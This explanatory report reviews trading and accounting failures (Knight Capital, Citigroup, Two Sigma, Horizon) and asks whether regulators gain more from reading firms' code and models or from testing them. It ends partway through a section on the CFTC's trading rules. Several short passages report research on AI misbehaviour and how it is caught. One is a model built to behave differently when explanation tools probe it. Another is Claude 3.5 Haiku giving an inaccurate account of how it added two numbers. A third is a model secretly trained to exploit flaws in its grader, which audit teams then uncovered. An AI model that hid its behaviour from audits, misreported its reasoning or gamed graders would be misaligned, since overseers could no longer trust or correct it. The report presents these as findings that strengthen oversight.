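In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same flag, a setting on an order that determines which function the router runs. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg.

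Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 of those stocks and about $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in the other 74.

Knight had time to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

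Knight's engineers then tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so more orders activated it and the problem got worse. An accurate list of what was installed on each server would have been more useful then than any record of trades.

The SEC identified inexpensive safeguards that could have averted the loss, including a second person to check the installation and a procedure for treating the emails as alerts. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes, but it fixed only that problem and did not review its controls as a whole. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure, and Knight settled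 without admitting or denying the findings.

Citigroup's London office had many more alerts than Knight, but its staff responded to them little better. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares together as a basket, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. Two British regulators later reconstructed the morning almost to the second in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

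| Time | What the systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | A field for checking the basket's value displayed −58,000,000 | The trader saw the expected number and continued |
| 08:56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling; hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders | The trader overrode all the other warnings |
| 08:56 | A confirmation box gave the remaining value, about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
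| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system issued 284 alerts about very large orders | The desk covering for the usual monitoring team escalated none of them |
| 08:56:40 to 09:10:30 | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | The same desk rang colleagues and read newswires to learn why the market was falling |
| 09:07 | A risk system displayed a position of minus $800 million, where the trader expected plus $1.075 billion | The trader went back and found the mistake |
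| 09:10:30 | The remaining orders stopped | The trader cancelled them after several attempts |
| 09:31 | | A separate control team emailed the monitoring desk, got no reply, and followed up four hours later |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

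The value field was wrong because a price feed was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so 58 million units looked like a sale of $58 million. Because of the same missing feed, the most useful of the 711 warnings, which should have given the value of the whole basket, instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". It was at the bottom of the list. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

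The alerts included soft blocks, which traders could override, and hard blocks, which they could not. The hard blocks and the later automatic suspensions kept most of the $444 billion from reaching the market, but the soft blocks stopped none of it. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order.

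Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The control team's monitoring system also filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, so the team saw few of them.

Citigroup had also received repeated warnings in earlier years. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. The PRA criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Citigroup added the missing block in London within 11 days of the trade, and regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million two years later.

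### Changes made after approval

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades on forecasts from many computer models, kept the parameters of some of those models in a database. Staff warned that numerous employees had unrestricted access to it, but the firm took four years to deal with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), which cites the SEC. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma would pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle charges over these failures and a separate breach of a whistleblower-protection rule. The firm had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

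The SEC then sued one of the firm's former modelers. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 the modeler secretly altered at least 14 models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while appearing to be original. Suppose two models both forecast that the same share will rise, and the firm buys $1 million of it based on each forecast. If the second model is only copying the first, the firm has unknowingly invested $2 million based on a single forecast. The SEC puts the harm to clients at $165 million or more.

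The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought criminal charges the same day. Its announcement, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, alleges that the modeler changed the parameters after the firm had approved the models, and received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. It also alleges that when the firm discovered the scheme, the modeler made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

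These are allegations, and the modeler has given a different account. In a December 2023 court filing, reported by ThinkAdvisor, the modeler blamed any losses on Two Sigma's weak controls and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If that is true, the firm's records look worse, because its approval files may have described many models that were no longer in use.

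### Courts trusted a record that was wrong

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, and their contracts generally required them to repay any cash missing from the branch. From 1999 the Post Office gave them a new accounting system called Horizon, built by ICL, later part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference, and in many cases prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

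Some of the money recorded as missing had never existed. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash, and a fault led Horizon to record the delivery four times. The system showed £32,000 received, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches since 2010.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In the original version of Horizon, some of these entries looked as if the subpostmaster had made them, so the audit trail could attribute a Fujitsu engineer's entry to the person the Post Office was accusing of theft.

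Fujitsu had a second, more accurate set of records, in which its engineers logged known errors and fault reports as they dealt with them. Subpostmasters on trial generally did not see these logs, and English law made it hard for them to challenge the accounts without such evidence. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

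The two sets of records came together in court only after more than 500 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in it could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, concluded that some senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original system was capable of error.

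### Checks that do not depend on one record

Subpostmasters usually had no independent record they could use to dispute Horizon's figures. They could count the cash, but when their count differed from the system's, the Post Office generally treated the discrepancy as evidence against them.

Share trading is better protected because other firms record the same trades. Knight's own monitoring was late and inaccurate on 1 August 2012, but each exchange had a record of what Knight had bought and sold there. Citigroup's trader found the mistake in a similar way, by noticing a large difference between the value field and the risk system. The value field depended on the missing price feed, while the risk system tracked the position building up as the shares sold.

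A record is also easier to trust when the people it may incriminate cannot edit it. If Two Sigma had kept a hash chain of parameter changes and stored the latest hash outside the firm, the alleged cover-up would have been much harder.

The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a system is working. In May 2021 Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million child orders from a single client order, at about 600 a second. The bank had a control against duplicate orders, but a software bug had switched it off months earlier, so it raised no alarm. The exchange noticed the problem first. An investigator who saw only that control's alerts would have concluded that nothing was wrong. Firms can guard against this by sending occasional test orders that should trigger the alarm and recording whether they do.

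### Would reading the code have helped?

Someone who had read the relevant code in advance would probably have caught the fault in only one of the five cases, Horizon, and might have caught part of the fault at Citigroup.

| Failure | Time until a full official account | What people lacked when they needed it | Would reading the code have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 147 days | Linked records from all markets, with customers identified | Probably not |
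| Knight Capital | More than 14 months | A reliable list of the software on each server | Only by checking all eight servers |
| Citigroup | Two years | The basket's total value in the warnings | Partly |
| Two Sigma | About 17 months after the alleged changes ended | Control over who changed parameters | Only by reading the live version |
| Horizon | About 20 years after installation | Fujitsu's error logs, and a record of remote changes | Yes, in part |

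The official dates overstate how long it took to find the cause, because legal settlements are slow. Citigroup's trader found it about three minutes after noticing the strange position.

A reviewer of Knight's new code would have found that it worked, as it did on seven servers. A very careful reviewer might have objected to reusing an old flag, but Knight planned to delete Power Peg, so the release would still have looked safe. The danger came from one server running different software from what Knight thought it was running. An engineer can find such a difference without understanding the program, by hashing the code on each server and looking for a hash that does not match.

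At Two Sigma, an inspector who read only the approved models would not have seen the later changes. Access to model internals could have exposed the alleged scheme only if the inspector had compared the parameters in use with the approved ones or tested whether supposedly independent models were making the same forecasts.

Someone reading Citigroup's code could have noticed a flaw, since a missing price should produce an error, not a value of −1. But the trading algorithm worked as the bank expected, and the most serious fault was that London lacked a block. Anyone comparing London's list of limits with New York's would have seen the gap, whereas finding it in the London code would have required thinking of the missing safeguard. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. A trial order sent through all of them with the price feed switched off could have exposed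 both problems.

In the flash crash, an outsider could have understood the selling program in a few minutes, and might well have asked why it had no price limit. They would have found it much harder to predict what would happen when many other firms' programs reacted to it, because no single firm had the code for all of those programs and the outcome also depended on how many buyers stayed in the market that afternoon.

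Horizon is the best argument for reading code. In 1998, before the national rollout, ICL had an internal team examine the part of the system that handled transactions at the counter. The team's report, which the public inquiry later published, was scathing about the programming. It cited a needlessly complicated routine for changing a number from positive to negative. ICL patched the code instead of rewriting it. The company had this warning before the first wrongful prosecution, but the defendants who could have used the report did not know it existed.

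### Failures that never reach an official report

This comparison can include only failures that somebody investigated, and investigations mostly follow large or visible losses. Several of the smaller incidents are public only because of a bigger one. The PRA described Citigroup's million orders of May 2021 in a notice about the basket trade of 2022, and the SEC described Knight's accident with test data in its order about the $460 million loss. Other firms have presumably had similar accidents that never became public, including some in which a person read the warning and stopped the system in time, so this comparison probably makes alerts look less effective than they are.

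The law also influences what investigators report. The SEC charged Knight under a rule that requires brokers to have adequate risk controls, and British regulators fined Citigroup for weak systems and controls. A regulator that must prove controls were poor will describe them in detail. It may write less about a badly designed model if no rule made the design unlawful.

Horizon nearly escaped proper investigation because the organisation that held the records also prosecuted the people who disputed them. The fault became public because some subpostmasters campaigned for years. Harm to individuals can be even harder to detect when a model makes predictions. If a credit model wrongly refuses one good applicant in 50, no market falls and no position builds up in an account. The applicants never receive the loans they would have repaid, so the lender's records contain no evidence of the mistake.

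## What does opening a model reveal?

The engineers who criticised Horizon's code in 1998 were reading instructions that other programmers had written, but many credit models now learn their rules from data. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists decision trees and neural networks among the models that banks use for credit scoring. An inspector who opens a lender's model may find a rule that fits on one sheet of paper or billions of unlabelled numbers.

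### From a scorecard to a large language model

A points-based scorecard is the easiest kind of credit model to read. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points, adds points from the card below, and approves anyone who reaches 590.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 60; one: 20; more: 0 |
| Share of credit-card limit in use | Under 30%: 45; 30% to 70%: 25; over 70%: 0 |
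| Age of oldest account | Over five years: 30; otherwise: 10 |

An applicant with one missed payment, 40% of the credit limit in use and a seven-year-old account scores 575, so the lender refuses the application. Anyone with the scorecard can see every factor the lender uses, and that paying the balance down below 30% of the limit would lift the score to 595. The scorecard alone doesn't show whether the points are right. Checking whether people with one missed payment really default more often requires repayment records, and checking whether the account-age rule shuts out recent immigrants requires data on who the applicants are.

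Boosted trees are harder to read. A decision tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions and gives each a number at the end, and a small one is about as readable as a scorecard. Boosting builds hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. If a model has 500 trees with eight endpoints each, an applicant's score is the sum of 500 numbers drawn from 4,000. An inspector with the file can calculate any score exactly, list every factor the model uses and search for a forbidden one, such as sex. But the effect of a card balance may be spread over 200 trees that combine it with other factors, so the inspector has to change the balance and see how the score changes. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

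No single parameter in a large language model stands for income or postcode. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and someone reading one a second would need about 5,500 years to finish. An inspector who opens such a model learns its size and design and, more usefully, can run it without the vendor's help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes the weights, outsiders struggle to predict the model's behaviour or find its limits.

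The same paper, from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable", which people often use interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches its output, and explainable if a person can give reasons for the output. A scorecard is both, while boosted trees are at best explainable. The American standards agency NIST uses the terms almost the other way round, so a regulation that requires either one needs to define it.

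### How Shapley values divide up a score

Firms use explanation methods for models that nobody can read directly. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that SHAP was one of the most widely used methods at British financial firms. It relies on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. In a credit model, the players are the factors, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline.

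Suppose a model gives a score of 600 to an applicant with neither a steady job nor a low card balance, 640 to one with only the steady job, 610 to one with only the low balance, and 700 to one with both. The applicant with both scores 100 points above the baseline, and the method divides those points between the two factors by adding the factors in every possible order.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
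|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 640 − 600 = 40 | 700 − 640 = 60 |
| B first, then A | 700 − 610 = 90 | 610 − 600 = 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 65 | 35 |

The two values add up to exactly 100, which is a large part of the method's appeal. However, A alone adds only 40 points and B alone adds only 10. The other 50 appear only when an applicant has both. The Shapley values split these 50 points equally between the two factors, which hides the interaction.

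A second model could give the same four applicants scores of 600, 665, 635 and 700. It has no interaction between the factors, but its Shapley values are also 65 and 35. If the pass mark is 660, the second model approves an applicant with a steady job and a high card balance, while the first refuses them. An inspector who saw only the explanations for applicants with a steady job and a low card balance could not tell the two models apart.

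Extended versions of the method report interactions between pairs of factors. A model with 518 factors has 133,903 pairs, so the extended report soon becomes as hard to read as the model. Even the ordinary calculation requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations of 518 factors has 156 digits. In practice, software samples them or uses shortcuts. *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, a column on the trade site Risk.net, reports that most analyses now take minutes and that free software can do them almost off the shelf.

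### When explanations disagree or mislead

Two correct explanations of one decision can differ because they measure different things. In the first model above, A adds 40 points by itself and B adds 10. For an applicant with both factors, removing A would subtract 90 points and removing B would subtract 60. The Shapley values are 65 and 35. All three pairs of numbers are accurate, but a lender that wanted to play down the card balance (B) could report it as 10 points, and one that wanted to stress it could report 60.

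In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers also ran several explanation methods on the same models, including one trained on German credit data, and the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, and many picked a favourite method.

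Some explanations are also unstable. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The alterations are random, so a second run can produce a different list of reasons for the same refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this among five weaknesses of explanation methods. The other four are that an explanation may not match what the model did, may not hold for other applicants, and may be plausible but misleading, and that there is no agreed standard for judging whether it is correct.

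To work around the missing standard, Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, two economists whose work the BIS paper cites, created artificial loan data in which they chose the factors that caused default. They trained opaque models on the data and checked whether the explanations identified those factors. SHAP did better than a method that shuffles one factor at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, but the results varied considerably with the dataset and the model. A bank could test its own explanation software in the same way before relying on it.

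In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small rise in a factor would raise the output. For such questions, they recommend changing the factor and running the model again.

A firm can also mislead on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration. Both explanation methods query a model with artificial applicants, many of them unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that judged real applicants by race or sex but applied an innocuous rule to those it recognised as artificial, so the explanations reported that rule. Software has changed since 2020, but a supervisor should still check for this weakness, most simply by testing the model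 on real applications.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that arises even without such trickery. The lender, which has an interest in the answer, usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the baseline, and an applicant who disputes the explanation can't point to a single correct one. Explanation methods are therefore more trustworthy when a firm's engineers use them to find faults than when the firm uses them to defend a decision.

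### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders and courts should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation that matched the model in every case would itself be the model, so the lender could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some applicants. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, a refused applicant doesn't know whether theirs is among the other 10%.

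Rudin's second claim is that when data come as tables of meaningful facts, as credit files do, many different models usually predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be readable. In 2018 Rudin and colleagues entered a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain an opaque model of loan repayment. They submitted a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried.

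A larger comparison partly supports this claim. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained models on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The 2023 version of the paper reports how well each kind of model predicted default within two years. The middle column below shows how often, in 1,000 pairs of one person who repaid and one who defaulted, the model would give the better score to the person who repaid. The last column shows the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, so lower is better.

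| Model | Pairs ranked correctly, per 1,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 518 variables | 867 | 0.0934 |
| Better of two neural networks, 518 variables | 864 | 0.0950 |
| Logistic regression, 518 variables | 863 | 0.0955 |
| A commercial credit score alone | 843 | 0.1031 |

Logistic regression multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Lenders have used it for decades, and many scorecards are logistic regression models with rounded weights. The boosted trees beat it by only four pairs in 1,000, so choosing the simpler model sacrifices little accuracy.

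A regression with 518 weights is hard to read, though, and the weights can mislead when two variables carry nearly the same information. This happens even in one of the paper's regressions that has only eight variables. Two of them record whether a recent premium card's balance and its credit limit are missing from the file, and their weights for predicting default are about +9.50 and −9.49. The two values are usually missing together, so the weights nearly cancel, but someone reading each weight separately might conclude that a missing balance greatly raises the risk of default and a missing limit greatly lowers it.

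When Blattner and colleagues cut the model to five variables, it became easy to read, but its error rose to 0.1103, higher than the error from using the credit score alone. Rudin would probably object that five straight-line effects are a poor example of a readable model. A good scorecard uses bands and thresholds, and a generalised additive model fits a separate curve for each factor that a reader can inspect individually, but the study tested neither kind of model.

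The card accounts are also old. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) found, across ten credit datasets, that deep neural networks did not beat boosted trees. A newer type of model may change the comparison. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on millions of artificial tables that outperformed boosted trees on real datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Large lenders have far more data than that. Rudin's claim holds up well enough for them that those who want an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy they would lose by using a well-built readable one.

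### Banning complexity or auditing it

Blattner and colleagues mainly wanted to work out what a regulator should do when it cannot take in all of a lender's model. Their theory treats this as a game between a lender, which builds the model, and a regulator with different aims. The regulator sees only a summary, which it makes by taking a few variables and finding the weights on them that come closest to reproducing the model's scores. Statisticians call this a linear projection.

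The regulator has two options. It can ban complex models, allow only a few variables and dictate their weights. Alternatively, it can permit any model and dictate only the weights in the summary, but then the lender can do as it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

A small example shows when each option is better. A score depends on two independent facts, each true of half of all applicants. The first is a past default. The lender and the regulator agree that it should lower the score by 10 points and that a clean record should raise it by 10. The second is a home-equity line, a loan secured on the borrower's house. The lender regards it as a good sign and wants to add 4 points for having one and subtract 4 for not having one. The regulator fears a fall in house prices and wants to subtract 2 points for having one and add 2 for not having one. The regulator can monitor only one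 of the two facts.

| Policy | Points for a home-equity line | Distance from what the regulator wants | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow any model; audit the weight on past default | +4 | 6 | 36 |
| Ban complexity; use past default only | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Allow any model; audit the weight on the home-equity line | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing the home-equity line is better than a ban because it settles the dispute and still lets the lender use past defaults. Auditing past defaults is worse than either, because the two sides already agree on them.

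The general rule has the same form. Write L for the lender's preferred score and R for the regulator's. Auditing is better for the regulator if and only if

smallest average of (L − R − audit summary)² < smallest average of (R − simple model)²

where each side uses the best available weights. In words, auditing wins when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model is. The theory favours simple models when the two sides disagree strongly about many things that no short summary can capture, or when a simple model is already close to what the regulator wants. If the two sides differ only about which applicants matter most, a flexible model needs no restriction, because the best prediction for each applicant is the same for both.

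The theory also implies that the regulator should choose the variables in the summary to suit the issue in dispute. Most explanation software picks the variables that best describe the model as a whole. If the concern is a gap between ethnic groups, the summary should instead use the variables that best predict an applicant's group, even if they predict default less well.

### Results on American credit files

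Blattner and colleagues then tested the policies on the credit-card data. They trained boosted trees on over 200,000 borrowers, using 518 variables, and tested them on borrowers who were not in the training data. The model did not use ethnicity. The researchers estimated minority status from names and addresses, and assumed that the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment. Each audit summary used five variables. The figures below are from the May 2024 version, the latest revision.

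| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary aimed at the gap | Near 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, weights chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, weights chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The approval gap is the amount by which approvals of non-minority applicants exceeded approvals of minority applicants. The general summary focused on past trouble with debt. One of its constraints reduced the weight on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, from 0.256 to 0.143. For someone whose share was 10 points higher than another applicant's, this took 1.1 points off the predicted chance of default. The targeted summary added variables about access to credit, such as the person's average card limit and whether they seemed to pay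 off their balance each month.

In Blattner and colleagues' results table, a simple model reduces the gap by 3.5 points, to 1.0, when the regulator sets the weights, and to 1.8 when the lender does. Their introduction incorrectly gives the reduction as only 1.0 point. Simple models therefore removed most of the disparity, and nearly as much as the general audit did. The stronger argument for auditing is accuracy, since both audited models predicted repayment better than either simple one. However, the targeted audit raised the error by about a tenth, to the same level as the commercial credit score alone.

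The advantage of auditing was less clear in a second test, about recessions. The researchers took 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. The regulator cared only about bad times, while the lender gave them a weight of 20%. Either kind of audit cut the complex model's error in bad times from 0.178 to about 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. But the targeted audit raised the error in good times from 0.093 to 0.125.

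Blattner and colleagues describe the result as a gain for both sides, but this depends on who would design the simple model. With the lender's own 80–20 weighting, the targeted audit gives an average error of 0.131, compared with 0.142 for the simple model the regulator would impose and 0.123 for the one the lender would choose. Few regulators dictate the weights in a credit score, so a lender facing an ordinary ban on complexity might reasonably prefer the ban to the audit.

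The study also assumes that the regulator knows the true pattern of repayment and can calculate exactly which weights to demand. Its main comparison limits both the simple model and the audit summary to five variables, although results were similar with ten and twenty.

A regulator could run the audit that did best in the study without reading the model. It would need the applicants' data, their scores and some estimate of group membership, which a lender with good records could supply without disclosing the model's weights. Because the summary uses real applicants, the trick that fooled LIME and SHAP would not work against it in the same way. This result supports looking closely at what a model does much more strongly than it supports disclosing the model's internals.

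A regulator can run checks of this kind before the lender makes any loans. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) stresses this advantage of software over human loan officers, whose policy nobody can fully write down and test in advance. A regulator that waits for defaults may punish a lender for a recession the lender could not have foreseen. However, testing early may take more staff and data than counting bad loans, and it works best when future applicants resemble those in the training data.

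### What supervisors plan to do about opaque models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed five countries' existing guidelines on banks' use of models and found that few mention explainability by name, yet most require it in effect. Boards must understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers must document its logic, and independent staff must judge whether it is sound. The guidelines also set stricter requirements for riskier models and count complexity as a risk, so complex models face the strictest explanation requirements even though they are the hardest to explain.

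Models bought from vendors make compliance even harder. Half the firms in the 2024 British survey reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. American guidelines allow a bank to rely more on testing when a vendor keeps its methods secret. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates instead tells firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for use if they do not fully understand it.

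*Managing explanations* recommends that supervisors accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks and add safeguards. Where banks use models to calculate their required capital, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of loan or apply an output floor, which stops a model from reducing the requirement below a set level. The paper also recommends that supervisors train their staff to evaluate AI. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, welcomes this approach as more pragmatic than a strict reading of current rules, which would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. An internal chatbot would face lighter demands than a system that makes decisions about customers.

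Giving up a readable model makes sense only if the less readable one really performs better. On the credit-card data, a bank that replaced logistic regression with boosted trees would have gained very little. The gain may be much larger in fraud detection or document reading. A supervisor can find out how large it is by asking for a side-by-side test against a readable model.

The BIS is also building tools that supervisors can use themselves. It started *Project Noor* with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and later added the Saudi Central Bank as a partner. The project is meant to produce a prototype that lets supervisors see which factors influenced a decision, check whether a model treats similar customers alike, and test how easily its outputs change. Firms remain responsible for explaining their own models, and the project will not set standards.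 According to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*, the partners planned to work with AI companies and banks for 12 months, focusing on opaque models in consumer banking.

According to a Hong Kong news report, *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出* (李, 2026), the head of the Hong Kong authority expected the Noor toolkit to be tested in the last quarter of 2026 and launched early in 2027. He presented it as a way to help the industry judge whether AI applications are reliable and explainable, a wider audience than the supervisors the BIS first designed it for. Noor cannot fix the weaknesses of the explanation methods it uses, but a supervisor that runs the tests itself doesn't have to accept the method, settings and baseline that suit the firm.

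### How far researchers can read a large language model

Explanation methods query a model from outside, while interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a language model into ideas that people recognise. This is difficult because the model usually stores an idea as a pattern across many numbers, and each number belongs to many patterns. Researchers often train a second network to separate the patterns. They then look at the text that activates each pattern, and strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's answers change as expected.

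*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used these methods to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the answer roughly while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This is another reason to treat a model's account of its own reasoning only as a lead.

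The team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those accounts covered only part of the computation. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours, and a loan application with bank statements runs to thousands. The model is several generations old and the tools have been improving. But in 2025, researchers could use them to answer only some specific questions about a model, not to produce a complete description that a supervisor might approve.

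Some of the best evidence that access to a model's internals helps comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the test can't show how much each contributed.

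Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used model internals to correct racial and gender bias in language models screening job applicants. When the task included realistic details, such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between racial or gender groups, and instructions not to discriminate did not reliably help. The researchers located the patterns that represented race and gender inside each model and neutralised them, which usually brought the difference below one point and always below 2.5. They did this without understanding the rest of the model. They measured the bias before and after by changing the names on otherwise identical applications and comparing the decisions, a test that anyone able to run the model could repeat.

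## Should supervisors be able to read a firm's code and models?

A supervisor can run its own tests on a firm's model only if the law gives it access. Banking supervisors in Europe already inspect the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. In the United States, the futures regulator sought a similar right to inspect trading programs in 2015 but gave up in 2020.

### A plan to keep trading code on file

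The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) proposed new rules for programs that trade futures. By then, an automated system was on at least one side of more than 60% of futures trading by volume. Most of the proposal covered familiar safeguards such as testing, constant monitoring by trained staff, and pre-trade controls, which automatically block orders that exceed set limits. But it also required each trading firm to maintain a source-code repository, with a copy of all the code it used in live trading and an audit trail of who made each material change, when, and why.

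The repository was controversial because the proposal placed it under the CFTC's general record-keeping rule, which requires firms to keep records for five years and produce them when any representative of the agency asks. Staff could therefore have demanded a firm's trading program without a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that the recipient can contest in court.

Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called this "the most important and effective provision in the proposed rule". It argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone, and that access to code would help them explain disruptions afterwards. Trading firms and exchanges, including Citadel, Two Sigma and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, replied that the CFTC should get code only by subpoena. But two hedge fund associations were willing to accept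 a duty to preserve code, as long as the CFTC could not take it at will.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised version of the proposal, partly addressed the critics' objections. The agency said it had never meant to gather the industry's code in a central store. Under the new text, it could obtain code only if the commissioners voted to issue a subpoena or make a "special call". The subpoena was for investigating suspected violations, and the special call was for when market oversight staff needed to understand something such as an unexplained disruption. The revision also counted configuration files and parameters as source code, so firms would have had to preserve parameter changes of the kind that prosecutors later alleged at Two Sigma.

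Firms would also have had to keep their log files for five years, an idea that came partly from the industry. At a CFTC round table in June 2016, a representative of KCG Holdings, the company formed when Knight Capital merged with a rival, said that logs would be among the first things to check after a trading problem, and that the firm might then bring in a developer to go through the code. Another trading firm, Optiver, said a log could show whether an order came from a person, market data, a changed parameter or the code itself.

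### What the commissioners disagreed about

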